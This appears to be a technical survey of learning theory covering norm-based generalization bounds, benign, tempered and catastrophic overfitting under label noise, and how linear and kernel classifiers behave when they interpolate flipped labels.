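A better formula of the same kind could not improve on this bound much. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) includes a nearly matching lower bound, which shows that for some data distributions, a classifier with the given margin can have an error close to this limit, up to constants. A much tighter bound would have to use more information about the data than the norm and the size of the ball.

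### Large norms with small errors

In *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning*, Belkin and colleagues argue that norm-based bounds cannot explain how well kernel classifiers do on noisy data. Their theorem concerns the Gaussian kernel and inputs from a bounded region of d-dimensional space. It assumes that the labels are noisy in at least part of that region, so that even the best classifier makes mistakes. Take any function f in the kernel's function space that classifies all n training examples correctly, with yf(x) above some fixed positive number t for at least a fixed share of them. Then, with high probability,

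‖f‖ > A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants. Without the condition on t, one could make the norm as small as one liked by scaling f down. An exact fit meets it automatically, but so does any other classifier with no training mistakes and a modest margin, whatever loss or algorithm produced it.

The proof starts with all functions whose norm is below R. By a standard result, the training loss and expected loss of any such function differ by at most a small amount plus a multiple of √(V/n), where V is the fat-shattering dimension. This dimension resembles VC dimension but counts points that the functions can separate with a given margin. The noise keeps the expected loss from being close to zero, so a function with zero training loss has a sizeable gap between the two losses. Such a gap is possible only if V is at least proportional to n. For the Gaussian kernel, V grows no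 faster than (ln R)^d, so ln R must be at least proportional to n^(1/d).

Most bounds for kernel methods grow as a power of the norm and shrink as a power of the dataset size n. By the theorem, these bounds diverge as n grows when the labels are noisy. Belkin and colleagues knew of two bounds that depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but neither applies to exact interpolation.

In high dimensions, though, the theorem is weaker than the phrase "nearly exponential" suggests. With d = 50, raising n from ten thousand to a million raises n^(1/d) only from 1.20 to 1.32. The theorem would predict a tenfold increase in the norm only if B were about 20. It does not specify B, so the experiments are better evidence at realistic sample sizes.

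One artificial dataset had 50 input dimensions. The first was normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for one class and 10 for the other, and the remaining 49 carried no information. On clean labels, a Gaussian-kernel classifier trained until it made no mistakes had a small norm and optimal accuracy, while an interpolating classifier had a larger norm and the same accuracy. Adding 1% label noise increased the norm more than tenfold, yet both classifiers had a 1% error on noisy test labels, the lowest possible. At 10% noise, their errors were slightly above the optimum.

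Belkin and colleagues then moved the class centres to two standard deviations apart, so that the labels were already unpredictable, and adding more noise hardly changed the norm. The same contrast appeared in real data. On MNIST, where nearly all the labels are right, 1% noise raised the norm significantly. On TIMIT, a collection of speech sounds on which the best systems at the time had error rates above 30%, 10% noise changed it only marginally. Accuracy fell gradually on both datasets, roughly as it would for an optimal classifier.

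The change in the norm depended mostly on how clean the data had been before, while the change in test error depended on how much noise was added. The norm therefore seems to be a poor measure of damage. The unit-ball condition does not explain this mismatch, because K(x, x) = 1 for the Gaussian kernel, so every example has length exactly 1 in feature space. A tenfold increase in the norm allows a hundredfold increase in h. The resulting bound may still be true, but it cannot explain why the error stayed at 1%.

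Training times also showed that noise is much harder for a smooth kernel to fit. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes through the data to fit the original labels and 873 to fit random ones. The less smooth Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), needed 4 and 7 passes. The two kernels still had similar test errors, with and without added noise.

### An exact check in the Gaussian model

On the digits, unlike in these kernel experiments, the norm and the error rose together. The earlier Gaussian example, in which label flips reduce the slope a, shows how far that relation can hold. Above the threshold, minimum-norm least squares has

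‖w‖² = a²/γ + (1 − a²)/(γ − 1).

The first term comes from the signal and the second from fitted noise. The values below come from this formula and the earlier formula for the clean test error.

| γ | ‖w‖² at ρ = 0 | ‖w‖² at ρ = 20% | Clean error at ρ = 0 | Clean error at ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.21 | 7.92 | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 33.9% | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 36.1% | 42.5% |
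| 10 | 0.104 | 0.109 | 42.0% | 45.4% |

Near the peak, label noise almost doubles the squared norm of the weights. At γ = 10, it adds only about 4%, because the drop in the signal term nearly cancels the rise in the noise term. The error still rises by more than three points.

The classification error depends on the angle between w and the true weights β. The cosine of this angle is (a/γ)/‖w‖. At γ = 10, noise cuts the numerator by 40% and raises ‖w‖ by 2%. If only ‖w‖ had changed, the error would have risen by less than 0.2 points. At γ = 1.1, the increase in ‖w‖ accounts for 1.9 to 3.2 points of the 6.6-point rise in error, depending on whether one changes ‖w‖ or the numerator first. So even near the peak, a good part of the rise comes from the smaller numerator, which reflects the signal lost to label flips.

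The norm is also a poor guide to the best model size here. On clean labels, going from γ = 2 to γ = 10 reduces the squared norm by a factor of more than six but raises the error by eight points. The norm can be very small because the model has learned very little.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the general relationship between the norm and the squared-error risk in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*. With isotropic features, a signal of strength r² and noise of variance σ², the risk of an interpolating model rises with the norm when ‖w‖² is above r² − σ² and falls with it below that value. The norm alone does not determine the risk. With r² = 10 and σ² = 1, the squared norm is 12 at both γ = 2/3 and γ = 1.25, but the risk is 2 at the first and 6 at the second.

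For random features, their results are more favorable to Lee and Cherkassky. If the training set size and noise level are fixed, the risk past the threshold is a linear function of the squared norm, so the two fall together during the second descent. The slope does not depend on the noise, but in general the intercept does, so two models trained at different noise levels can have the same norm but different risks.

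Their formulas also suggest how noise can make the weights much larger while doing little harm. As the number of features goes to infinity, noise of variance σ² adds σ²/λₙ to the squared norm and σ²T/(n − T) to the risk. Both λₙ and T depend on the number of examples, n, and on how unevenly the features vary. If λₙ is small and T is far below n, noise increases the norm steeply but hardly changes the risk.

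### Norm bounds that allow for noise

Belkin and colleagues concluded from their experiments that kernel methods need a theory "not dependent on norm-based concentration bounds". Other negative results supported this. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter questioned whether uniform convergence, the approach behind VC bounds, could work at all in high dimensions. A uniform bound limits the gap between training and test error for every model in a class at once, including bad models that training would never produce.

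Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, got around part of this by considering only models that interpolate. They studied linear regression with normally distributed features and independent label noise. Let T now stand for the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every interpolating weight vector of length at most B has a squared error on noisy test labels of no more than

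B²T/n,

times a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. B must be at least the length of the true weights β.

The leading constant of 1 is what makes the result useful. When the features vary in enough directions, the shortest interpolating weights have a length of about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/T) or less. Putting this length into the bound gives

(σ + ‖β‖√(T/n))².

If T/n is small enough, the second term vanishes and the bound approaches σ², the error that even a perfect model makes on noisy labels. The noise makes the weights much longer, but the extra length adds only this unavoidable error to the bound. With a leading constant of 3, the bound could never fall below 3σ². A loose constant does no harm when the best possible error is zero, but with label noise it makes the bound too loose to be useful.

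Peter Bartlett and Philip Long showed in 2020 that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the trained model and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues reply that this result rules out bounds that ignore both the training error and the noise level, whereas theirs uses the fact that the training error is zero. They also bound the total error rather than the excess over the best possible error. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends the approach to models with any training error, including ridge regression.

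None of this fully answers Belkin and colleagues. For the Gaussian kernel, T is 1, so the simple form of the bound diverges whenever the squared norm grows faster than n. Koehler and colleagues can tighten the bound by treating the few directions of largest variance separately, but their proof assumes normally distributed features, which kernel features are not. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar result to hold more widely.

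*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2022) keeps the Gaussian features but allows almost any relation between the labels and a few directions in feature space, including flipped class labels. In the isotropic example, T/n equals γ, so the simple bound is γ‖w‖². At γ = 10, the bound rises from 1.04 to 1.09 as ρ rises from 0 to 20%, while the true squared error on noisy labels rises from 0.98 to 1.06. The theorem also lets us leave out the part of w that points along β, and the bound then equals the true squared error in the limit of large n and p.

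The norm of the weights can account for squared error very precisely if we scale it by the length of the inputs and separate out the signal. But it explains little about classification error, because these squared errors are about the same as those of a model that always predicts zero.

For the maximum-margin classifier, Zhou and colleagues replace the squared error with the squared hinge loss, which is (1 − yf(x))² when yf(x) is below 1 and zero otherwise. This loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the error rate, but label noise makes the bound loose. At ρ = 10%, a classifier that predicts every true label correctly has a squared hinge loss of at least 0.36 on the noisy labels, reached with scores of +0.8 and −0.8, although its error on those labels is only 10%.

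Larsen and Schalburg's bound applies directly to the error rate and allows for examples that the model does not fit. If a share τ of the training examples falls short of the margin, the bound starts at τ instead of zero, and its other terms still depend on ‖w‖²/n. A soft-margin SVM that left the flipped labels unfitted would have τ near ρ and could keep its weights short. An interpolating model has τ = 0, but it needs weights long enough to give every wrong label the full margin. In the isotropic example, R²‖w‖²/n is 1 + (1 − a²)/(γ − 1), which is above 1 at every size past the threshold, so the theorem does not apply there.

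## When can a linear classifier fit wrong labels and still predict well?

A linear classifier can fit every wrong label and still predict almost perfectly if it has many more features than training examples and the true classes are far enough apart. Researchers call this benign overfitting, meaning that the error of an interpolating model approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows. If the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of examples, flipped labels cause extra error that more data does not remove.

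### How a wrong label can do almost no damage

Most of the theory for classifiers assumes two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ. An input of true class y (±1) is yμ + z, where z is a vector of p independent standard normal variables. The signal strength is S = ‖μ‖².

With 800 training examples, 80,000 features and S = 100, the inputs have a variance of 101 along μ, the only direction that carries information about the class. Along every other direction they have a variance of 1. These weak directions make the training examples easy to tell apart, because the noise vectors z of any two examples are almost orthogonal. Each vector is about 283 long, and the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.0035.

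To move one training example's score from +1 to −1, the model can add −2z/p to its weights, where z is that example's noise vector. This typically changes the score of a new input by 2/√p, or 0.007. At ρ = 10%, about 80 labels are wrong. The weight changes that fit them partly cancel on a new input and together shift its score by about 0.06.

For minimum-norm least squares, a short calculation gives the resulting error. Let u be the weight along μ. The other weights have to fit whatever u leaves unexplained, and their squared length is about the sum of the squared residuals divided by p − n. The minimum-norm solution picks the u that makes the total length smallest. In the limit of large n and p with p/n = γ, the clean test error is Φ(−d), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t and

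d² = (1 − 2ρ)²S²(γ − 1) / [(γ + S)(γ + 4ρ(1 − ρ)S)].

In the example, a new input's score averages 0.40 in the direction of its own class, with a standard deviation of 0.083. That makes d about 4.8 and the clean error less than one in a million, even though the classifier has fitted all 80 wrong labels.

Interpolating models did much worse in the earlier Gaussian example because the direction that determined the label had no more variance than any other direction.

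### Which feature variances allow it

For regression, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which patterns of variance make overfitting benign. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after removing the k strongest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

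R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, label noise of variance σ² then adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the risk. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k* strong directions from n examples. The second is the cost of spreading the rest of the noise over the weak directions. Overfitting is benign when both terms tend to zero and r₀/n does too. This last condition keeps the total variance small compared with n times the largest variance, so that the model doesn't lose the signal among the weak directions.

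A covariance with ten directions of variance 1 and 80,000 of variance 0.001 fits the description when n = 800. After removing the ten strong directions, both effective ranks are 80,000, or 100 times n, while r₀ is 90. The noise term is σ²(10/800 + 800/80,000), or about 0.02σ². The weak directions have a total variance of 80 and act on the strong ones like a ridge penalty of λ = 80, which shrinks the fitted signal by about 9%. As n grows, overfitting stays benign if the number of weak directions grows faster than n and their total variance grows more slowly than n.

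Variances of λ_k = 1/k² do not meet the conditions. The variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k, which is about k times the (k+1)-th variance, so r_k is close to k. No group of weak directions is therefore large enough to absorb the noise. r_k reaches a multiple of n only when k does, and the noise then adds a constant multiple of σ² to the test error however large n becomes. Bartlett and colleagues showed that, among fixed infinite sequences of variances of the form k^(−α)(ln(k + 1))^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign.

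Isotropic features fail for a different reason. When p is much larger than n, the noise term is small, about σ²n/p. But r₀/n equals γ, and the model misses nearly all of the signal, as the largest models did in Werner's simulations.

The proof assumes that the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables. Random ReLU features of images don't satisfy this assumption, so for the digits the conditions suggest when the classifier will predict well but don't guarantee it.

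### Guarantees for the maximum-margin classifier

When a classifier is trained on the logistic or exponential loss, the examples with the largest loss affect training most, so a few wrong labels could have far too much influence. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that this does not happen when there are enough features, because the exponential losses of any two training examples then stay within a constant factor of each other. The model can use irrelevant features to accommodate each wrong label individually, much as a soft-margin SVM uses its slack variables ξᵢ.

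Their theorem bounds the noisy test error of the maximum-margin classifier by

ρ + exp(−cS²/p).

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

p ≥ C·max(nS, n² ln(n/δ)), S ≥ C ln(n/δ), n ≥ C ln(1/δ) and ρ ≤ 1/C,

where C is a large constant that the theorem does not specify. The flips need not be random. An adversary may choose them, within a limit on their overall rate. Beyond the ρ that random flips make unavoidable, the harm is at most the exponential term, which vanishes if S² grows faster than p. The requirement on p is severe, though: with 800 examples, n² ln n alone is about 4.3 million features.

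Wang and Thrampoulidis relaxed it for isotropic Gaussian noise and random flips. Their guarantee that the SVM matches minimum-norm least squares on flipped labels, which needs p above constant multiples of n ln n and nS, lets them bound the least-squares error instead. If S is also above a constant and ρ is below a small one, the noisy test error is at most

ρ + exp(−cS²(1 − n/p − C/√S)² · n/p).

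The exponent contains S²n/p instead of S²/p, so more training data helps. As p/n grows, the error tends to ρ if S grows faster than √(p/n). The condition on nS also keeps S below about p/n. With 10,000 features per example, these limits on S are roughly 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The exact formula agrees with this bound when S is well below γ, because d² is then close to (1 − 2ρ)²S²n/p.

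Adding more and more irrelevant features to a fixed signal makes both bounds worse. Chatterji and Long simulated this with 100 training examples, 5% flipped labels and between 100 and 3,000 features. The first 100 features each agreed with the true label 70% of the time, and the rest were coin tosses. The maximum-margin classifier fitted every training label in all 500 repetitions. As the number of features grew beyond 100, its test error fell and later rose again.

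This simulation lies far outside the range of their theorem, since n² ln n is about 46,000 even for 100 examples, but the least-squares formula predicts the same shape. For a given signal, its error is lowest at

γ = 1 + √((1 + S)(1 + 4ρ(1 − ρ)S)).

With Gaussian features and the simulation's signal strength, S = 16, error is lowest at about 510 features when the labels are clean and about 930 when 5% are flipped. Label noise can therefore increase the best size for an interpolating model, even when all the additional features are useless.

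### When features only keep pace with the data

The guarantees above need the ratio of features to examples to grow without limit. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied what happens when it does not. They kept the two-class Gaussian model, fixed γ at a constant above 1, and required S to be at least a constant times ln n. With probability at least 1 − c/n, three results hold:

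- With clean labels, the maximum-margin classifier has a clean test error of at most about n^(−c), which vanishes as the data grow.
- With flipped labels, its clean test error is at least min{Φ(−2), (ρ/(cγ))·exp(−cγ/ρ)}, whatever the value of n.
- With the same flipped labels, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate passes through a classifier whose clean test error is again at most about n^(−c).

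Here c stands for a positive constant that may differ from line to line.

The proof of the second result uses the training examples that belong to class +1 but carry the label −1. An interpolating classifier puts all of them on the negative side of its boundary, so their average is also on that side. This average is μ plus the mean of about ρn/2 noise vectors, and that mean has a length of about √(2γ/ρ). The class centre μ is therefore either on the wrong side or within about √(2γ/ρ) of the boundary. New inputs of class +1 scatter around μ with a standard deviation of 1 perpendicular to the boundary, so a fixed share of them must fall on the wrong side. If n grows at fixed γ, the number of features grows in proportion to the number of mislabelled examples, so the distance √(2γ/ρ) does not change.

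The argument assumes only that the classifier makes no training mistakes, so it also covers minimum-norm least squares. But the bound is tiny because it must hold even for the best interpolating classifier. At γ = 2 and ρ = 10%, the distance is 6.3 standard deviations, which guarantees an error rate of at least about one in eight billion. The theorem shows that some damage remains, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much.

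The least-squares formula does give an estimate. If S grows without limit, d does too when the labels are clean. With flipped labels, it approaches

(1 − 2ρ)√(γ − 1) / (2√(ρ(1 − ρ))).

The next table shows the clean test error that remains in this limit. The SVM values come from a similar calculation with the constraint yf(x) ≥ 1 instead of an exact fit. None of them are published measurements.

| γ | Least squares, ρ = 10% | SVM, ρ = 10% | Least squares, ρ = 20% | SVM, ρ = 20% |
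|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 22.7% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.002% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

With clean labels, every entry would be zero. At γ = 2, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the least-squares classifier's error on new inputs from zero to 9%. The SVM does better because it can leave correctly labelled examples with scores above 1.

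The table also shows why the theorem does not contradict the earlier guarantees. Wen and colleagues' lower bound and the actual error both tend to zero as γ grows. The assumptions also cannot all hold once n is large enough, because Wang and Thrampoulidis need p/n to exceed a multiple of ln n, and a fixed ratio eventually fails to do so. Wen and colleagues describe the difference as a phase change and leave open where it happens. In the formula, the remaining error falls steadily, without a sudden change, and the number of features needed depends heavily on the flip rate. At 10% flips, ten features per example make the damage negligible. At 40%, the rate in one of Wen and colleagues' simulations, least squares needs about 97 features per example to bring the remaining error down to 2.3%.

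Lee and Cherkassky's classifier with 2,000 features and 800 digits has γ = 2.5, a ratio at which flipped labels would do lasting harm in this model. The classifier's second descent on noisy digits is therefore consistent with the theory of benign overfitting, although real images differ from Gaussian noise in many ways.

### Why early stopping avoids the damage

Wen and colleagues analyze one pass of gradient descent over the data to prove the third result. The learning rate is so small that the scores stay near zero, so each example changes the weights by nearly the same multiple of yx, where y is its given label. After the pass, the weights are close to a multiple of the average of yx over the training set. Computing this averaging classifier doesn't involve dividing by small singular values or fitting individual labels.

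In the Gaussian model its clean error is Φ(−d) with

d² = (1 − 2ρ)²S² / ((1 − 2ρ)²S + γ),

which grows without limit as S does, flipped labels or not. At γ = 2, S = 16 and ρ = 10%, the averaging classifier has a clean error of about 0.01%, compared with 14% for minimum-norm least squares. It gets nearly all of the mislabelled training examples "wrong", meaning that it assigns them to their true class.

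Even where fitting the noise is harmless, it may not be the best choice. Wang and Thrampoulidis analysed ridge regression with clean labels and found that, when no direction has much more noise than the others, a stronger penalty always lowers their bound on the classification error. An infinitely strong penalty gives the averaging classifier. But if one direction has far more noise than all the others together and carries no signal, averaging lets that noise into the weights, and with enough features the interpolating solution does better than any ridge penalty. In one of their simulations, with 30 training examples and one direction that had ten times the variance of all the rest combined, the best penalty was zero once the number of features was large.

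### Strong signals and weaker assumptions

Until recently, the guarantees for flipped labels covered only signals with S below about p/n. One might expect larger signals to be the easy case. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, showed that this is true only for clean labels. Their bound on the noisy test error of the maximum-margin classifier, for isotropic noise of roughly constant length, is

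ρ + (c/(1 − 2ρ)²)·(ρn/p + 1/S + p/(nS²)).

The last two terms shrink as the signal grows, but ρn/p does not depend on S, so it dominates when S is well above p/n. In a more restricted setting, they also proved a lower bound that changes in the same way, so the change is not an artifact of the proof.

Multiplying each training input by its given label puts the correctly labelled examples in a cluster around μ and the mislabelled ones in a cluster around −μ. An interpolating classifier has to give both groups positive scores, but any weight along μ that raises the scores of one group lowers those of the other by the same amount. As the groups get further apart, the classifier's weights therefore turn away from μ, the direction that separates the true classes. If all the noise vectors are orthogonal, the weight vector is proportional to a weighted average of the label-multiplied inputs. The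 mislabelled examples' share of that average is about ρ when the signal is weak and approaches one half when it is very strong, however few they are.

The classifier can still predict well because a small component along μ is enough in high dimensions. The noise in a new input has a length of about √p, but its component along any given direction is only about 1 in size. For normally distributed noise and p well above n², Hashimoto and colleagues found the exact condition under which overfitting is benign, which is that S grows faster than √(p/n). Their upper bounds also apply to noise with much heavier tails than the normal distribution, and to examples of very unequal length. These bounds require only slightly more than two finite moments, and in the paper's simulations benign overfitting appeared to fail with fewer than two.

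These results are for classifiers without an offset. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) adds one. The offset acts as a constant feature shared by all examples, which makes them slightly less orthogonal, so the proof needs a larger total variance. For isotropic noise the existing conditions ensure this, but for unequal variances the requirement can be stricter. With flipped labels, the requirement includes a factor of 1/ρ. This factor probably comes from the method of proof, a possibility Kondo raises for the extra conditions in general. Kondo interprets the factor as high noise requiring a larger dimension, but 1/ρ falls as the noise rises, and the corresponding theorem for clean labels has no such factor.

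For regression, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) considers norms of the weight vector other than its length, such as the sum of the absolute weights. For the ordinary length, the paper's criteria match those of Bartlett and colleagues. For other norms, Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can behave very differently, so a guarantee proved for Gaussian inputs may not hold for real ones.

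## How do kernel classifiers respond to wrong labels?

A kernel classifier is the limit of a random-feature model as the number of features p grows on a fixed training set, so it sits at the far end of the second descent. Only the amount of data can still vary. A larger training set contains more wrong labels, but each one affects a smaller region of the input space. With common kernels and few input dimensions, these two effects roughly cancel, so adding data never eliminates the damage. With many dimensions, the same kernels can fit wrong labels with almost no harm.

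### How far a wrong label reaches

If a kernel classifier fits its training labels exactly, changing one label from +1 to −1 adds a bump to its score function. The bump equals −2 at that example and zero at every other training example. Its shape between the training examples determines how much the wrong label affects predictions on new inputs.

With the Laplacian kernel, inputs on a line and plenty of data, the fitted function is close to straight segments joining neighbouring points. Flipping one label from +1 to −1 therefore changes the function by −2 at that point, and the change shrinks linearly to zero at the two nearest neighbours. If both neighbours are labelled +1, the score has the wrong sign up to halfway to each of them and is unaffected beyond them. The Gaussian kernel produces much smoother functions. A function that smooth can equal −2 at one point and zero at its close neighbours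 only by swinging widely between the points or further out, as a high-degree polynomial would.

The kernel's eigenvalues express this difference in numbers. A kernel is a sum

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …,

where the eigenfunctions φ_k are mutually orthogonal over the input distribution and have mean square 1. Kernel interpolation is therefore minimum-norm least squares on infinitely many features with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. The first eigenfunctions are usually smooth and the later ones wiggly. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the kernel can combine a great many wiggly functions into a narrow spike at little cost in norm. If they fall fast, it has to build the bump mostly from smooth functions, which reach far.

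### Which spectra are benign, tempered or catastrophic

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) sorts learning methods by their test error as the training set grows without limit. For squared error on noisy labels with noise variance σ², overfitting is benign if the test error approaches σ², tempered if it approaches a finite value above σ², and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. For classification with two equally common classes, the corresponding limits are the Bayes error, a value between the Bayes error and 1/2, and 1/2.

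Their theorem for kernels starts from an approximate formula for the test error. The fit recovers a share L_k = λ_k/(λ_k + κ) of the component along φ_k, and without a ridge penalty the constant κ takes the value at which all the shares add up to n. For large n, the error from missing signal vanishes, and the test error is close to

σ²n / (n − L₁² − L₂² − …).

When λ_k = 1/k², the earlier example of variances that are not benign, the shares are 1/(1 + κk²). They add up to about π/(2√κ), which must equal n, so κ = (π/(2n))². With 800 examples, the fit recovers more than half of each of the first 509 components, along with the noise in them. The squares of the shares add up to about n/2, so the test error tends to 2σ². Half of that is noise in the test labels, which no classifier can avoid. The other half comes from noise in the training labels and persists as n grows.

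The same calculation for other spectra gives the theorem:

| Eigenvalues | Ridge penalty | Limiting test error |
|---|---|---|
| any, if the kernel can express the target | fixed and positive | σ² |
| 1/(k (ln k)^α), α > 1 | none | σ² |
| k^(−α), α > 1 | none | ασ² |
| k^(−ln k) or faster | none | infinite |

In the power-law case, the excess error is (α − 1)σ², so halving the noise variance halves it, but adding data eventually stops reducing it. The Laplacian kernel in d dimensions has α = 1 + 1/d, so its excess error is σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall roughly like exp(−k^(2/d)), which makes its overfitting catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for overfitting to be benign without a regularization penalty.

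In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) attribute the different outcomes to the built-in ridge penalty from the weak directions, which they measure by the effective rank r_k divided by n. If the eigenvalues decay as a power law, this ratio approaches a constant, so the penalty keeps up as n grows. If they decay exponentially, the ratio shrinks like 1/n. They proved that the error is at least proportional to n under exponential decay, and that it stays bounded under a power law, provided the features are independent.

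A kernel's actual eigenfunctions are not independent, because they are all functions of the same few inputs. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with inputs on a disk, the Laplacian kernel was tempered but a kernel derived from a two-layer ReLU network was catastrophic, although both have power-law spectra. On a line, the Laplacian kernel's tent-shaped bumps produce straight segments between noisy labels. The noise variance along a segment averages two thirds of σ², so the limiting error is 1.67σ² rather than the theorem's 2σ². The spectrum seems to predict the type of overfitting fairly well, but the amount less reliably.

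### From squared error to wrong classifications

With flip rate ρ, the average label at an input of true class y is (1 − 2ρ)y, and the noise variance is 4ρ(1 − ρ). A score with the wrong sign misses this average by at least 1 − 2ρ, so

clean test error ≤ excess squared error / (1 − 2ρ)².

If the squared error is benign, the classification error on clean labels goes to zero. The classification error can also go to zero when the squared error is not benign, because only the sign of the score matters. Even with an infinite squared error, a classifier can do better than guessing, because a few regions with enormous scores can dominate the average squared error.

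For tempered kernels, treating the fitted noise as normally distributed gives a rough estimate of the clean error. The estimate uses the earlier formula for two well-separated Gaussian classes, with γ − 1 replaced by 1/(α − 1). For the Laplacian kernel, 1/(α − 1) equals the dimension d, so at ρ = 20% the estimated clean error is 23% in one dimension, 4.7% in five and 0.9% in ten. In one dimension, the exact clean error away from the class boundary is ρ, or 20%, because the sign of the score is the label of the nearest training example.

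*Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) gives a more direct result on flipped labels. Its classifier takes a weighted vote of all the training examples, weighting an example at distance r in proportion to 1/r^β. The weight becomes infinite at r = 0, so the classifier fits every label. If β is larger than the dimension d, nearby examples dominate, overfitting is tempered, and the clean error is at most about ρ, up to logarithmic factors. If β is smaller than d, distant examples outweigh nearby ones, and for some true class boundaries the error stays at a constant level however few labels are wrong. Overfitting is benign only when β = d. The number of examples within distance r grows like r^d, so when β = d each doubling of the distance adds about the same total weight, and the other examples soon outweigh a single wrong neighbour.

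### Peaks as the data grow

When n is too small for these limits to apply, a kernel's error can rise with more data. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives an error formula for any kernel and sample size, with a separate term for label noise. If the kernel has N equal eigenvalues and no others, the formula reduces to the isotropic least-squares formula with N in place of p, so the error peaks at n = N only when the labels are noisy.

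For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of a kernel such as the Gaussian fall into groups of equal values. The first groups after the constant correspond to about d linear eigenfunctions, d²/2 quadratic ones and d³/6 cubic ones. The classifier learns one group after another as the training set grows, and its error can peak each time the number of examples matches the size of a group. In 100 dimensions, the first two peaks would be near 100 and 5,000 examples.

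The later groups again act as a built-in ridge penalty on the group being learned. If the noise is weak compared with this penalty, there is no peak. A wide Gaussian kernel puts little weight on the later groups, so it is more prone to peaks than a narrow one. Canatar and colleagues found that within each stage the error is lowest when the built-in penalty divided by the total eigenvalue of the group being learned equals the noise-to-signal ratio.

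They also tested the formula with Gaussian kernels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding label noise with a variance of 0.5 produced a peak, and measurements over 150 training sets showed that the peak came entirely from variance in the predictions. As with ordinary least squares, peaks can still occur with clean labels, because any part of the true labels that the kernel cannot yet express acts as noise on the current group.

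### Few input dimensions

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that tuning the width of a Laplacian kernel cannot make interpolation harmless. In any fixed odd dimension, the squared error stays above a positive constant as n grows, even if one chooses the width after seeing the data.

The proof covers wide and narrow kernels separately. With n training examples in d dimensions, neighbouring examples are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. Unless the kernel is much narrower than this, the fitted function is smooth enough that each noisy value distorts it within about that distance. Each distorted region has a volume of about 1/n, so the n regions together cover a constant share of the space. If the kernel is much narrower, the function drops towards zero between the examples and loses much of the signal.

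A very narrow kernel classifies better than its squared error suggests, because only the sign of the small remaining score matters. That sign is the label of the nearest training example, so a very narrow Laplacian kernel has a clean error of about ρ. This error is lasting, but much lower than that of guessing.

Later work suggests that the Laplacian kernel is not a special case. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) extends the result to a broad class of kernels that depend only on x − x′, again for any choice of width. *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* (Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro, 2024) shows that tuning the width of a Gaussian kernel never makes interpolation consistent, and that with enough noise the interpolating model has a higher squared error than a model that always predicts zero.

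In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) drop the kernel and consider every function that fits the labels exactly with a norm within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The norm measures smoothness by the size of a function's derivatives. For a certain range of smoothness, the excess error of all these functions stays above a positive lower bound as n grows, under squared error and many other losses. The bound weakens as the allowed factor increases, so much rougher functions could do better.

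*Mind the spikes* (2023) gives its own proof that ordinary kernels of this kind fail at any width, but it also introduces kernels that avoid the problem. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) summarises these as the sum of a smooth kernel and a small multiple of a very narrow one. If the narrow kernel has height c and no training example lies within reach of another's spike, the similarity matrix is K + cI, where K is the smooth kernel's matrix. The coefficients are then (K + cI)⁻¹y, the same as in ridge regression with penalty c. A new input almost never falls on a spike, so it gets the ridge prediction. At each training example, the spike adds the difference between the ridge prediction and the given label, so the classifier fits every wrong label.

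### Many input dimensions

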